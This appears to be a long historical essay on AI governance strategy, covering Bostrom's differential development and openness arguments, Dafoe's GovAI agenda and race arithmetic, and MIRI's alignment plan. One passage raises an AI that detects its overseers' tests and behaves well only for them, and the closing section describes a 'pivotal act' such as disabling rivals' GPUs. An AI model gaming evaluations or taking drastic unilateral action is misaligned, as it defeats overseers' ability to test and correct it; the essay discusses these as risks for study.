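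A member of the reading group objected that everyone would endorse this principle beforehand, but whoever gained an advantage would then abandon it. The member concluded that the parties would have to bind their projects together early, so that none could break away and win alone. A principle cannot replace such an arrangement, though it may make one easier to negotiate.

Bostrom thought that an international project might need almost unachievable security, perhaps with near-complete isolation from the outside world. Brundage replied that a highly secretive project makes less sense if building AI is a long, incremental slog, so the proposal assumes that AI could improve quickly once researchers find the right approach.

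A software developer in the reading group worried about the quality of software written by a large international project. In his experience, such projects run late and produce bugs, and small teams whose members know each other well write the best software. He proposed that one team write the AI while outside teams watched its work and searched for flaws. This would keep some of the checks of an international project without requiring every country to help write the code.

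### The order in which technologies arrive

Besides collaborating, people can influence how technology develops by changing what they develop first. Bostrom argued that society should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that increase existential risk, and speed up those that protect against it. He called this differential technological development, a term that Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

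The principle applies even to technologies that people will eventually invent anyway. A method for aligning superintelligence would be useful if researchers found it a year before the first superintelligence was built, but a two-year delay could make it useless. Alignment research is therefore a strategic measure as well as a technical one, and in Yudkowsky's terms a local one.

Bostrom applied the principle to whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in enough detail for a computer to run it. *Superintelligence 27* (2015), also from Grace's notes, summarises his analysis. If emulations came first, the group that developed them might gain a longer lead over everyone else and could then develop AI with little interference. In the race model, a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions.

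But the world would then go through two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to AI. Bostrom thought that emulation probably reduced the risk of the first transition, but he was unsure whether it reduced the total risk from both. He thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for someone who doubted that ordinary humans could solve the control problem, and weaker for someone who feared that partial knowledge of the brain would lead to brain-like AI. People with the same politics could therefore want different technologies first because they disagreed about how hard alignment is.

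Brundage agreed with the general principle but complained that Bostrom gave little guidance on which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how.

In his final chapter, Bostrom discussed what people should do immediately. *Superintelligence 29* (2015), the last of Grace's notes, reports that he favoured problems with a deadline. An answer about AI safety loses its value if it comes too late, whereas mathematicians can leave many theorems to later generations, who may have better tools.

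Bostrom first proposed strategic analysis and building a community of capable people and well-informed donors who could respond to its findings. The analysis would particularly look for considerations that could reverse a person's view of what to do. For example, the race model's result on information suggests that openness between rivals, which looks helpful, can make a disaster more likely. Bostrom then listed technical safety work and better practices among AI researchers as further measures that might be cost-effective.

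His reason for this order was uncertainty, not a view that strategy matters more than alignment. Someone who doesn't yet know which measures help and which do harm has good reason to find out first. That reason weakens as the deadline approaches, because analysis takes time that researchers could spend on a safety method.

### Openness in AI research

The race model raised several practical questions, including whether AI researchers should publish their work. Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing discoveries as one way to reduce enmity. But if the leader's discoveries help rivals catch up, its lead shrinks. In the model, when a lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1 at an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

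Bostrom examined this trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separately considered openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought greater openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, and that openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good in the long term too. But openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer when advanced AI arrived. A team might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed its work or reduced its system's performance.

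Yudkowsky had worried that people could misuse open research. Bostrom's argument applies even if every team means well, because a close race can push careful teams to cut their precautions.

### Deriving policy aims from the situation

By 2016, a year before Dafoe's programme began at Oxford, Bostrom was also working on public policy with Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), they assumed that superintelligence might arrive this century, without trying to show that this was likely, and asked what governments and others should want in that case.

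People disagree about what governments should do even without superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues asked how superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those were, so that they didn't have to defend one political theory. If someone now gives an objective an emphasis X, and the future has a special feature Y, the task is to find a function f that gives the new emphasis, f<sub>Y</sub>(X). In the simplest case, f adds something to X, so everyone should care more about the objective than they do now. They called this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a set of arrows, one at every point. Here each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way to move from it.

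The people who build superintelligence put everyone else at risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger, so anyone who gives fairness some weight should want her to share the benefits too.

Another feature is the wealth that superintelligence might create. Bostrom and colleagues imagined giving every person on Earth a basic income of $40,000 a year. To pay for this with 5 per cent of the world's output, the economy would have to grow to between 50 and 75 times its size when they wrote, or about six doublings. In such a world, it would matter less whether the rich give 1 per cent or 10 per cent than whether they give anything. A person who cares only slightly about global poverty could therefore support a policy that would seem far too expensive today.

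They grouped the resulting aims under four headings:

| Heading | Special features of the situation | Aims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | Huge gains, a risk of extinction, rapid change and possible failures of global cooperation | Reach safe superintelligence without needless delay; develop and use safety techniques; take drastic stabilising measures if necessary; limit disruption |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, and wealth and power could grow or change hands abruptly | Give everyone a share; support many people's values where this costs little; keep a reasonable degree of continuity |
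| Population | Digital minds may have interests of their own and could multiply quickly | Prevent their mistreatment; coordinate decisions to create new beings |
| Process | Unfamiliar technical questions, fast-moving events and norms that may stop working | Govern with wisdom and technical understanding; be able to act quickly; adapt rules and laws |

The safety aim combines alignment techniques that make superintelligence behave as intended, without excessive cost, delay or loss of performance, with governance that encourages developers to use them. In terms of the race model, researchers would make safety less of a competitive disadvantage while institutions reduced the pressure to skip it.

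Stabilisation is a more alarming aim because it could require intensive global surveillance, strict limits on scientific knowledge, or a single authority over the whole world. Bostrom and colleagues worried that superintelligence might lead to the invention of a cheap weapon that could destroy humanity, and that such measures might be needed to stop it spreading. They thought that perhaps one actor should gain enough of an advantage to impose order if cooperation failed. MIRI's founders had also thought that the first AI might give its makers this much power. An actor with that much power could prevent a catastrophe, but everyone else would have to trust it not to abuse its position.

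A fast takeoff could also leave too little time for treaties, which normally take years to negotiate and ratify. Bostrom and colleagues wanted governments to be able to make and carry out global decisions much faster, or else to slow AI development enough for ordinary politics to keep up. Slowing development would allow more debate, but it requires the sort of control over developers that Yudkowsky had thought very hard to achieve.

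Some of the problems they raised would remain even if alignment were solved and AI obeyed its makers perfectly. An AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would make consent a poor safeguard, so a contract might be valid only if the signer had an AI adviser too. Digital minds with voting rights could copy themselves to win elections. A democracy would then have to deny some of them an equal vote, restrict copying, or let those who could afford the most copies gain the most power.

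Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that their method works only if a special feature moves many political positions in a similar direction, rather than requiring a different response from each ideology. They also did not weight the aims against each other, so the method does not determine how much risk to accept for faster progress. People who will otherwise die of old age before superintelligence arrives could have reason to accept considerable risk.

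Bostrom and colleagues also left out any change in priorities that would be bad for everyone if everyone made it. For example, if superintelligence gave two states stronger reasons to attack each other, the list would not include "attack each other more." This is sensible for a list of shared aims, but in a race, each team has its own reason to cut safety even though all of them would be better off if none did. The list therefore describes what rivals should want from an agreement, but not how to get them to sign one and keep it. The researchers left concrete proposals to later work, and expected that these would have to suit the powers and political limits of whoever carried them out.

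## 2016–2021: the Governance of AI Program makes institutions central

International relations, Dafoe's field, has as one of its main questions how rivals make and keep agreements. Before he turned to AI, he studied why war has declined and the role of reputation and honour in starting it. His master's thesis dealt with technological determinism, the view that technology shapes societies more than societies shape it. One of his cases was Japan, whose rulers shut out most of the world until an American naval expedition arrived in the 1850s to demand trade. Dafoe concluded that military and economic competition limits how far people can choose the kind of society they live in.

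According to *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an 80,000 Hours interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe had been interested in AI since he was an undergraduate but meant to leave it until he had tenure. He used to tell friends that they still had time, because machines couldn't beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and Dafoe contacted Bostrom.

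Dafoe opened a 2017 talk to effective altruists in Boston by arguing that people who want to save lives should study rare, enormous wars. Small wars are far more common, he said, but the two world wars account for most of the deaths in violent quarrels. He applied the same reasoning to AI. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, there would be 10,000 trillion future lives to lose, so even a tiny change in the chance of extinction would matter. He offered the number as an aid to thinking and cautioned against taking it too seriously. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, he also said that people often wrongly assume that anyone who studies a technology's risks must think them probable.

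Someone at MIRI could accept all of this and still work only on alignment. Another conjecture in Dafoe's talk does favour work on institutions. Once developers have built the system they want to release, aligning it may not be very hard if they have enough time, because they can test it much as drug companies test a drug, but it may be almost impossible if they don't. If so, successful alignment depends heavily on whether developers have the time and the incentive to run the tests.

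The moderator found this optimistic, since people have argued for thousands of years about what a good life is. Dafoe replied that he meant only that someone who knows what they want might be able to build a machine that pursues it. What people should want, and how to combine their different wishes, were separate and difficult questions. Dafoe acknowledged a more serious problem for the conjecture in his 2018 agenda. A sufficiently intelligent system might work out how its overseers test it and behave well only for the test. More time for testing would then help much less.

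### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe listed four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Totalitarian governments could become almost impossible to remove. Surveillance and lie detection would help leaders find their opponents, and autonomous weapons would let them use force without soldiers who might refuse.
- Great powers could go to war, perhaps with nuclear weapons. If AI gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first, a government may attack out of fear, or a crisis may escalate faster than people can manage.
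- Developers could build broadly superhuman systems that are not fully aligned with human values.
- Competition could wear away things that people care about. If countries or companies gain an advantage by giving up privacy, for example, the others may have to give it up too.

Solving alignment would remove only the danger from misaligned systems. It could even make a dictator harder to overthrow, since his AI would reliably obey him. Even if MIRI succeeded, much of what Dafoe wanted to study would still need work. But someone who thinks misalignment is far more likely or far worse than the other catastrophes could reasonably start with alignment.

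Dafoe treated all four risks as externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. These harms also fall on other countries and later generations, which makes them especially hard to manage. He wrote that building the right institutions was "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for addressing the risks adequately. He thought that without such institutions, it might take a "technical miracle" to get through safely.

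Institutions strong enough to make every developer wait could give researchers as long as they needed to find an alignment method. If researchers never found one, the same institutions could stop anyone from building the system. The claim that the right institutions are sufficient is therefore fairly easy to defend, partly because people might only call institutions "right" if they were this strong. The claim does not mean that a treaty could replace an alignment method.

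Showing that institutions are necessary is harder. If a small team found a cheap and reliable alignment method early enough, most developers might adopt it without being forced to. Dafoe's phrase about a miracle suggests he thought this unlikely. MIRI's founders had placed their hopes in a small team because they thought the political alternative was even less likely.

### Planning a city

The agenda divides the field into three clusters of research. Dafoe compared them to the work of planning a new city, which requires people to study the price and strength of steel, understand the competing aims of developers, residents and businesses, and draw up a master plan.

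Research on the technical landscape covers what AI systems could do, when, and how safely. Dafoe first considered whether many powerful capabilities might arrive at once, because studying the order of their arrival would then be a waste of effort. This could happen through an overhang, a stock of some resource that a breakthrough suddenly makes useful. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he pointed out that training a system could take up to 100 million times as much computing power as running it. A laboratory that had just trained its first human-level AI might therefore be able to run 10 million copies on the same hardware, which would be a sudden change even if the system never improved itself.

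Dafoe cited Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MIRI for the view that progress could be rapid and general, and Hanson, Christiano and Grace for the opposing view. He did not choose between them, and his case for governance covered both possibilities, though they require different preparations.

Research on AI politics concerns how governments, companies, researchers and the public will pursue their interests, and how their rivalries could end badly. Research on ideal governance covers what they would build if they could cooperate. Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed of the three clusters. He saw a tension in it between security and autonomy, since the surveillance and central control that he, Bostrom and Flynn had considered as ways to prevent a catastrophe could lead to tyranny. He therefore wanted researchers to draw on what political scientists know about elections, independent courts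 and divided power.

### What safety costs

How strong institutions need to be depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. In economics, a production function describes how much output a company gets from its inputs. Dafoe proposed that researchers work out a safety production function, which would describe how much safety a developer gets from money, talent, computing power, time to evaluate the system, restrictions on what the system can do, and norms that encourage staff to report risks. The system's speed, generality and capability would also be inputs.

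Dafoe asked, among other things, whether developers have to spend the time and money early or late. He gave no equation, but he described one view on which a team could manage the problem with two years to work on the finished system and would find it nearly impossible without them. On that view the function is steep, so a moderate amount of extra time makes an enormous difference.

He sorted opinions about how hard the problem is by the resources safety would require relative to developing the system, measured in money, time or whatever is most appropriate.

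| Difficulty | Cost of safety, as a share of development cost | What this would be like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 1–10% | Modest effort reliably prevents a catastrophe |
| Medium | 10–100% | Building a safe nuclear power plant |
| Hard or near impossible | Over 100%, possibly far over | Building a spacecraft for a moon landing without ever having done a test launch |

For the moon landing, Dafoe cited Yudkowsky. He also allowed for a fourth answer, that nobody knows.

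People who place the problem in the medium class can still disagree about politics. Some think companies already have enough reason to be careful, as bridge builders do. Others expect consumers, courts and regulators to give them that reason after a few accidents. This assumes that people can recover from the early accidents, and Yudkowsky doubted that recoverable accidents would give much useful warning. Others expect humanity to muddle through, as it has so far with nuclear weapons. Pessimists think that overconfidence and the pursuit of profit and power will make developers less patient than they need to be.

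A developer's lead over its rivals limits how much time it can spend on safety. Suppose a developer needs 24 months to build an advanced system and is 6 months ahead of its only serious rival. It must do its safety work after building the system, and the rival does none. To finish first, the developer has to complete its safety work in less than 6 months, which is 25 per cent of its development time. In general, a developer with a lead of L months and a development time of T months has to keep its safety work below a fraction L/T of its development time to finish first.

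| Safety cost in this illustration | Time for safety work | Delay the rival would need to accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (easy) | 1.2 months | None |
| 50% (medium) | 12 months | At least 6 months |
| 150% (hard) | 36 months | At least 30 months |

If safety is easy, the developer can do the safety work without anyone else's help. In the medium case, something has to delay the rival by half a year, such as a law that makes both companies pass the same tests. In the hard case, the rival has to wait two and a half years, which is longer than the developer took to build its system. Other teams could catch up in that time, so an agreement to wait would have to include almost everyone who could build such a system.

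Dafoe drew a similar conclusion. If safety reduces performance only a little, and small gains in performance bring only small gains in money or power, the world can probably manage without "radical institutional innovation". Governance becomes much harder, and may need more extreme measures, if safety greatly reduces performance or if a small edge over a rival brings large rewards.

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment is extremely hard therefore has more reason to want powerful institutions than someone who thinks it is easy. But if alignment is harder, those institutions also have to demand more of governments and companies, which are then less likely to comply. Yudkowsky had put technical work first because he doubted that they would comply.

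In 2017 Dafoe agreed with him about the most extreme measure, stopping AI development. When someone in Boston asked why people shouldn't do this if AI had a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, Dafoe mentioned what they would give up, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and said that stopping was politically infeasible. His case for governance therefore depended on finding useful measures short of a halt. That case is strongest if safety is moderately difficult, because a delay of months or a few years could then decide the outcome.

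Technical research could also be done in advance. In the illustration, if researchers completed 32 of the 36 months of safety work before the developer finished building, the remaining four months would fit within its lead. This is a good argument for MIRI's approach, provided that most of the work doesn't require the finished system.

Alignment research could also make agreements easier to check. Dafoe asked whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities. If so, inspectors could confirm a system's objectives while learning less about how it worked. This would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy shown in the race model.

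### Races and ways to avoid them

Dafoe asked whether a race is most dangerous when the leader has only a small lead. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that it is, but Dafoe cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart. If close races are not more dangerous, a leading country has less reason to keep its discoveries secret.

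States can try to avoid or end a race by relying on informal norms, signing agreements and treaties, or setting up institutions. Dafoe suggested six conditions that would make cooperation on AI more likely, and gave a rough judgement of how AI compared with other fields.

| States are more likely to cooperate when | Dafoe's judgement in 2018 |
| --- | --- |
| They see large gains from agreement or great danger without it | Possibly favourable, if they come to think that racing could end humanity |
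| They already trust each other | Favourable by the standards of past arms races, because China and the West were on fairly cooperative terms |
| They agree on what counts as compliance | Unfavourable |
| They can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
| A state that cheats cannot quickly gain a dangerous advantage | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
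| They have few other reasons to cheat | Unfavourable |

Four of the listed conditions counted against an agreement, and the judgement about trust depended on diplomatic relations that could change within a few years. Dafoe saw these difficulties as a reason to start the research early, particularly on verification methods.

He described four kinds of international body that might help. The weakest would only set safety standards, so that everyone knew what compliance meant. He thought this was almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. The second would also inspect, rule on violations and authorise states to impose sanctions, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization do. The third could enforce its rulings itself. The fourth and strongest would have a monopoly on the dangerous technology and develop it outside the control of any great power.

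### The failed plan for nuclear control

States nearly created a body of the strongest kind for nuclear technology. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by American officials and scientists, proposed an international authority to control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations, but it failed. The historian Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons that could help people who might one day attempt international control of AI.

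Dafoe listed several lessons in his slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*. Scientists could be politically powerful and help states cooperate, and governments were willing to consider radical proposals. But the people involved often misunderstood one another. Secrecy worsened their judgement and, along with fear, gave some of them power at home. Cooperation depended on trust, which was scarce.

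The case is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that governments would fail to grasp the danger of a new technology in time. Within about a year of the first atomic bombs, officials were discussing whether to give up national control of them, but by then they had seen what the bombs did to two cities. Governments will not get a similar warning about AI if the first clear demonstration of its danger is the catastrophe itself.

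The plan's failure is also evidence for pessimism about treaties, though how much is debatable. Dafoe largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union, and told Wiblin and Harris that the episode was not a "clean, natural experiment" on whether international control can work. A different Soviet leader might have accepted it, but anyone planning an AI treaty has to expect difficult leaders too.

Dafoe thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear energy, for at least two reasons. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had identified activities that a country would have no reason to carry out unless it was considering a bomb, so inspectors would know which sites mattered. An AI that a company builds for an ordinary task can often do a dangerous one as well. States would also give up much more by restricting AI, because it could transform every part of the economy, while nuclear energy was useful but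 not essential.

### Structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that technology can cause harm by changing people's situation and incentives, even if it works perfectly and everyone means well. They called this structural risk. Most people who wrote about the dangers of AI divided them into accidents, in which a system does something its makers didn't intend, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this division leaves out a great deal.

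Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the railways worked as designed.

AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. Each nuclear power relies on being able to strike back after an attack, which it can do partly because its enemies can't find all its submarines and mobile missiles. If AI made these much easier to find by analysing satellite and sensor data, a government in a crisis might start a war by firing its missiles for fear of losing them, even if AI controlled none of the weapons.

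Incentives can also cause what look like technical accidents. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. The company chose not to use a safety method it had, as the race model predicts of a team under pressure.

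Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested recognising structural risk by asking whether the danger would remain if one person behaved differently. With an avalanche, it can be more useful to find out why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The Uber case is less clear by this test. An engineer who insisted on keeping the brake on might have saved a life, but another under the same pressure could have switched it off the next week. Many disasters involve both bad incentives and individual mistakes, so structural risk is more useful as a way of looking for causes than as a separate category of disaster.

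They therefore recommended that social scientists and historians, many of whom study how bad outcomes happen without anyone wanting them, join the engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy. They also recommended that states start developing shared norms and institutions before a crisis. They cited the 1972 treaty limiting ballistic missile defences and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals can do this.

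### Studies of China, public opinion and profits

Dafoe's programme was small. According to Dafoe in the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, it had five full-time researchers that year and a network of affiliates. They produced more than ten pieces of research, including the agenda.

The Chinese government had made AI a top priority, and Chinese companies were investing heavily in it. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* compared the government's strategy with its earlier plans for science and technology, and examined how its policies affected the supply of hardware, data and talented scientists. Ding also devised an index of a country's potential in AI and used it to assess China's capabilities. He went on to publish a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing about AI policy.

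Research of this kind matters because a mistaken belief can start a race. Dafoe's example was President Putin's widely reported remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin was giving schoolchildren feedback on their science projects at the time, and he also said that Russia would share its AI with other countries. But a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too, even if it is wrong. Accurate information about China could correct such a mistake. It could also intensify a race if it showed that the two countries were nearly level.

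Baobao Zhang and Dafoe published a survey of public opinion in the United States in 2019. They asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to develop and manage AI in the public interest, and whether people supported developing AI in general and high-level machine intelligence in particular. Women, poorer people, and those with less education or no experience of computer science were the most concerned. AI researchers therefore probably meet few of the people who are most worried about their work.

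Dafoe had explained in his agenda why public opinion could matter. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was not very important. The public was alarmed anyway, and within months that alarm had changed American technology policy. A similar reaction to AI could lead to careful regulation, a rush to compete, or a clumsy law. The survey recorded how Americans felt before any such event, so it is limited evidence of how they would react to one.

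Under the windfall clause, AI companies would promise to distribute profits above some very high threshold, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, to all of humanity. Bostrom had suggested the idea, and Cullen O'Keefe, Carrick Flynn, Ben Garfinkel, Peter Cihon and Dafoe worked on how to turn it into a legal commitment. They examined whether the law would permit it, who should receive the money and how to introduce the clause.

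A company gives up almost nothing by signing, because it will probably never earn that much. The promise also has value only if profits become extraordinary. If a company made a profit of $1.2 trillion in a year, for example, it would have $200 billion to give away, or about $25 for each of 8 billion people. If it made $10 trillion, each person would receive more than $1,100.

In the race model, the clause could reduce enmity, since a team loses less if a rival wins and has to share. Because a contract is harder to abandon than a principle, the clause also partly answers the objection that whoever wins will abandon any general promise to benefit humanity. But a company rich enough to owe trillions might also be powerful enough to resist the courts.

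### Preparing people before the decisions arrive

In September 2020 Dafoe published *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, an essay on how governance research could affect the world. He described several ways to picture advanced AI. One is a single superintelligent agent, a view he associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Another is an ecology of many systems, some of them more like services or corporations than agents, as Drexler and Hanson had imagined. A third is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that changes economies and armies without any one system taking over.

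Dafoe granted that people's priorities should depend on which picture they choose. The more they expect a superintelligent agent to emerge soon through rapid self-improvement, the more sense it makes to concentrate on technical safety and on the few groups likely to build that agent, which is close to MIRI's reasoning. If the danger instead comes from many systems and their effects on society, there are many more places to intervene, and existing institutions matter more. Dafoe gave weight to all three pictures, so he wanted researchers to work on a wide range of problems.

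He also wrote that technical safety and the management of competition are sometimes complements as well as substitutes. For example, a technical verification method can make an agreement possible.

Dafoe's theory of impact starts from the people who will make important decisions about AI, such as chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state. Research is useful if it helps them to decide well. It can do this by answering a particular question, as vaccine research does, but he estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of governance research came instead from researchers becoming more competent, gaining the authority to advise powerful people, and training others to join them. He still thought most researchers should aim to produce good research, because that is how they acquire expertise and a reputation.

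He illustrated this with nuclear weapons again. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his ideas helped Szilard anticipate an arms race and the need for global control. But no one could have written a workable plan for 1946 so far in advance. The negotiations depended on espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities involved. General Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, nearly prevented the Acheson-Lilienthal Report from appearing. Experts who wanted to help needed broad knowledge, the ability to adapt it quickly, and the trust of the people taking part.

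Dafoe predicted that any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead was almost certain to fail, but he thought researchers would still learn a great deal from trying to write one. In its summary of another of his papers from 2020, GovAI described much governance work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", when people have a chance to create lasting institutions.

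### Whether the work came too early

When Dafoe presented his ideas at Yale, someone asked him, "How will you be empirical about this?" Political scientists like to work with data and experiments, but nobody has data about a technology that doesn't exist. A researcher can easily spend years on a treaty for a kind of AI that no one ever builds.

Dafoe agreed that the future is hard to study. He thought social scientists should choose methods to suit the question, rather than limit themselves to questions that are easy to study. Researchers could also collect evidence in the meantime from historical cases, surveys, economic models and forecasts.

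Dafoe had several replies to people who thought that superintelligence was too far away to worry about. The machine-learning researchers in Grace's survey had given a median estimate of a roughly 10 per cent chance that AI would be better than humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25 per cent within two. Dafoe warned that they were not experts at forecasting, but he considered the figures high enough to justify preparing. He compared the situation to 1939, when the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 per cent and thought it conservative to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions.

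Dafoe also argued that the AI of 2017 could cause severe problems even if the technology never improved. Companies and governments could use it to replace large numbers of workers, build monopolies, watch whole populations or track nuclear submarines. This is a good reason to support governance research for someone who doubts that superintelligence will be built. It would persuade fewer people at MIRI, who were worried about superintelligence itself.

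The complaint that the research was too abstract to change decisions is harder to answer. By the end of 2018, Dafoe had spoken at a hearing of a European Parliament subcommittee, Ding had been invited to lecture to policymakers in Washington, and more than 50 news outlets had covered *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that Brundage led and the programme largely prepared. This attention does not establish that any government or company acted differently as a result.

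Dafoe's theory of impact explains why the programme might show little influence so early. It also makes the programme difficult to judge, because a group that is preparing well could look much the same for years as one that will never matter. GovAI did grow, in line with the theory, and in 2020 it reported a core team of nine researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators. Nobody could tell whether they would help anyone to decide well until governments and companies had important decisions to make about advanced AI.

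## 2013–2022: MIRI bets on alignment research

By its own later account, MIRI concentrated from 2013 on mathematical alignment research and on giving the young alignment field outside MIRI a good start. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who described MIRI as "sitting reclusively off by itself" and mostly leaving politics and outreach to others. She approved because she thought MIRI was working directly on the critical problem.

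MIRI still expected its research to change how people built AI. In MIRI's (2016) more optimistic scenarios, a research community would form, identify the problems and produce formal tools for solving them. AI researchers would meanwhile move toward a minimal consensus on good practice.

### Agent foundations

MIRI published its first technical agenda in 2014 and called the research "agent foundations". An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A real AI would be part of the world it reasons about, and much smaller than that world, whereas standard theories treat an agent as separate from its environment, as a chess program is separate from the board. A real AI would also have to reason about itself, and its parts might work against one another.

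MIRI (2017) divided the resulting problems into four groups:

- Decision theory: to compare two actions, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each one. An agent that knows its own program may be able to deduce which action it will take, and it is then unclear what "if I took the other" means.
- World-models: an agent can't store a complete model of a world that is bigger than itself and contains it, so it needs a sound way to reason with incomplete models.
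- Robust delegation: people who build an AI smarter than themselves have to be able to trust it with their goals. An AI that designs its own successor has the same problem.
- Subsystem alignment: part of an AI may pursue a goal that conflicts with the goal of the whole, much as a sales department can hit its targets by ruining the company's reputation.

The result that most excited MIRI's researchers was logical induction, which concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory treats a reasoner as already knowing everything that follows from its beliefs, so the reasoner would assign a probability of 0 or 1 to the claim that the trillionth digit of pi is even. A machine that hasn't had time to calculate the digit should assign a probability closer to one half. Logical induction describes how, in principle, a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to such claims and improve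 them as it thinks longer.

Soares did not expect machine-learning engineers to use this. He valued it because researchers had been unable to write down such a theory before. He called this kind of progress deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Yudkowsky compared the state of alignment to trying to land on the Moon before anyone had invented calculus or Newtonian mechanics, when testing bigger rockets wouldn't help much.

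Soares also argued that deconfusion should come before persuasion. In 1998, he wrote, conversations about AI risk went in circles and even people who later became serious thinkers on the subject talked nonsense, but by 2018 a 14-year-old could skip the confusion by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thought that scientists began to take the risk seriously only after the main people warning about it could explain it coherently. But AI also improved enormously over those twenty years, and AlphaGo's victory, which led Dafoe to contact Bostrom, did not depend on clearer ideas about alignment.

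Soares also thought, more practically, that MIRI could add more by working on the problem itself, because outreach and field-building already made up a large majority of the research activity inspired by concern about AI. He accepted that well-aimed outreach could be highly valuable. Dafoe could have agreed with all of this, since he advised researchers to follow their comparative advantage.

### Working backwards from a good outcome

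MIRI's 2017 fundraising post explains the strategy behind the research. MIRI's staff began with the outcome they wanted, asked what was most likely to bring it about, and repeated the question until they reached something people could do at the time. In chronological order, the plan runs as follows:

1. Leading AI researchers deliberately choose approaches that produce systems people can understand and align.
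2. A careful project with a technological lead builds a minimal aligned AI, which has only the capabilities it needs for the next step.
3. The AI performs a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks, and the resulting technology ends the period of acute danger.
4. In the stable period that follows, people improve their knowledge and judgement, and may solve the harder problem of aligning a fully autonomous AI.
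5. People decide what the long-run future should be.

MIRI wanted to put off the last decision because it expected that irreversible choices made under severe time pressure would be catastrophically bad. It wanted the first AI to be minimal because it thought every additional capability made alignment substantially harder. It later clarified that developers should still over-engineer this limited system for safety.

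MIRI meant its research to help with the first step. The second depends heavily on the organisation that builds the AI. MIRI said the project would need trustworthy command, strong security, a commitment to the common good, and a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. It did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

These are partly governance problems. A state could lengthen the project's lead by restraining its rivals, and a well-designed board could make the project's command more trustworthy. MIRI's plan could work without a treaty, but it needed one extremely well-governed organisation.

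MIRI thought other routes to a good outcome were less likely to succeed than this plan, but likely enough that the world should spend some additional resources on them. It also wrote that it knew of no better use for an additional dollar than MIRI, but this was in a fundraising appeal, so it is weak evidence about the value of the alternatives.

### The pivotal act

Ending the acute danger means preventing everyone else from building a misaligned AI. MIRI's researchers called an action that achieves this a pivotal act. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that his usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train large AI systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He said that he didn't advocate doing this, and that the example slightly overestimated how powerful the act would have to be.

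A pivotal act, like a treaty, would give people time by preventing anyone from building a dangerous system, but it would use technical rather than political means.

| | Pivotal act | Treaty to halt AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What stops other developers | A technical action, such as disabling their chips | Laws, inspections and penalties |
| Who has to agree | The team that controls the AI | Nearly every state where someone could build a dangerous AI |
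| What has to exist first | An AI that is powerful enough to do it and safe enough to use | Political will and a way to check compliance |
| How it could fail | The AI is misaligned, or governments resist | A state cheats, withdraws or never signs |

In the terms of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, a pivotal act is a local strategy meant to achieve the result of a unanimous one. This explains much of its appeal to people who had given up on worldwide agreement.

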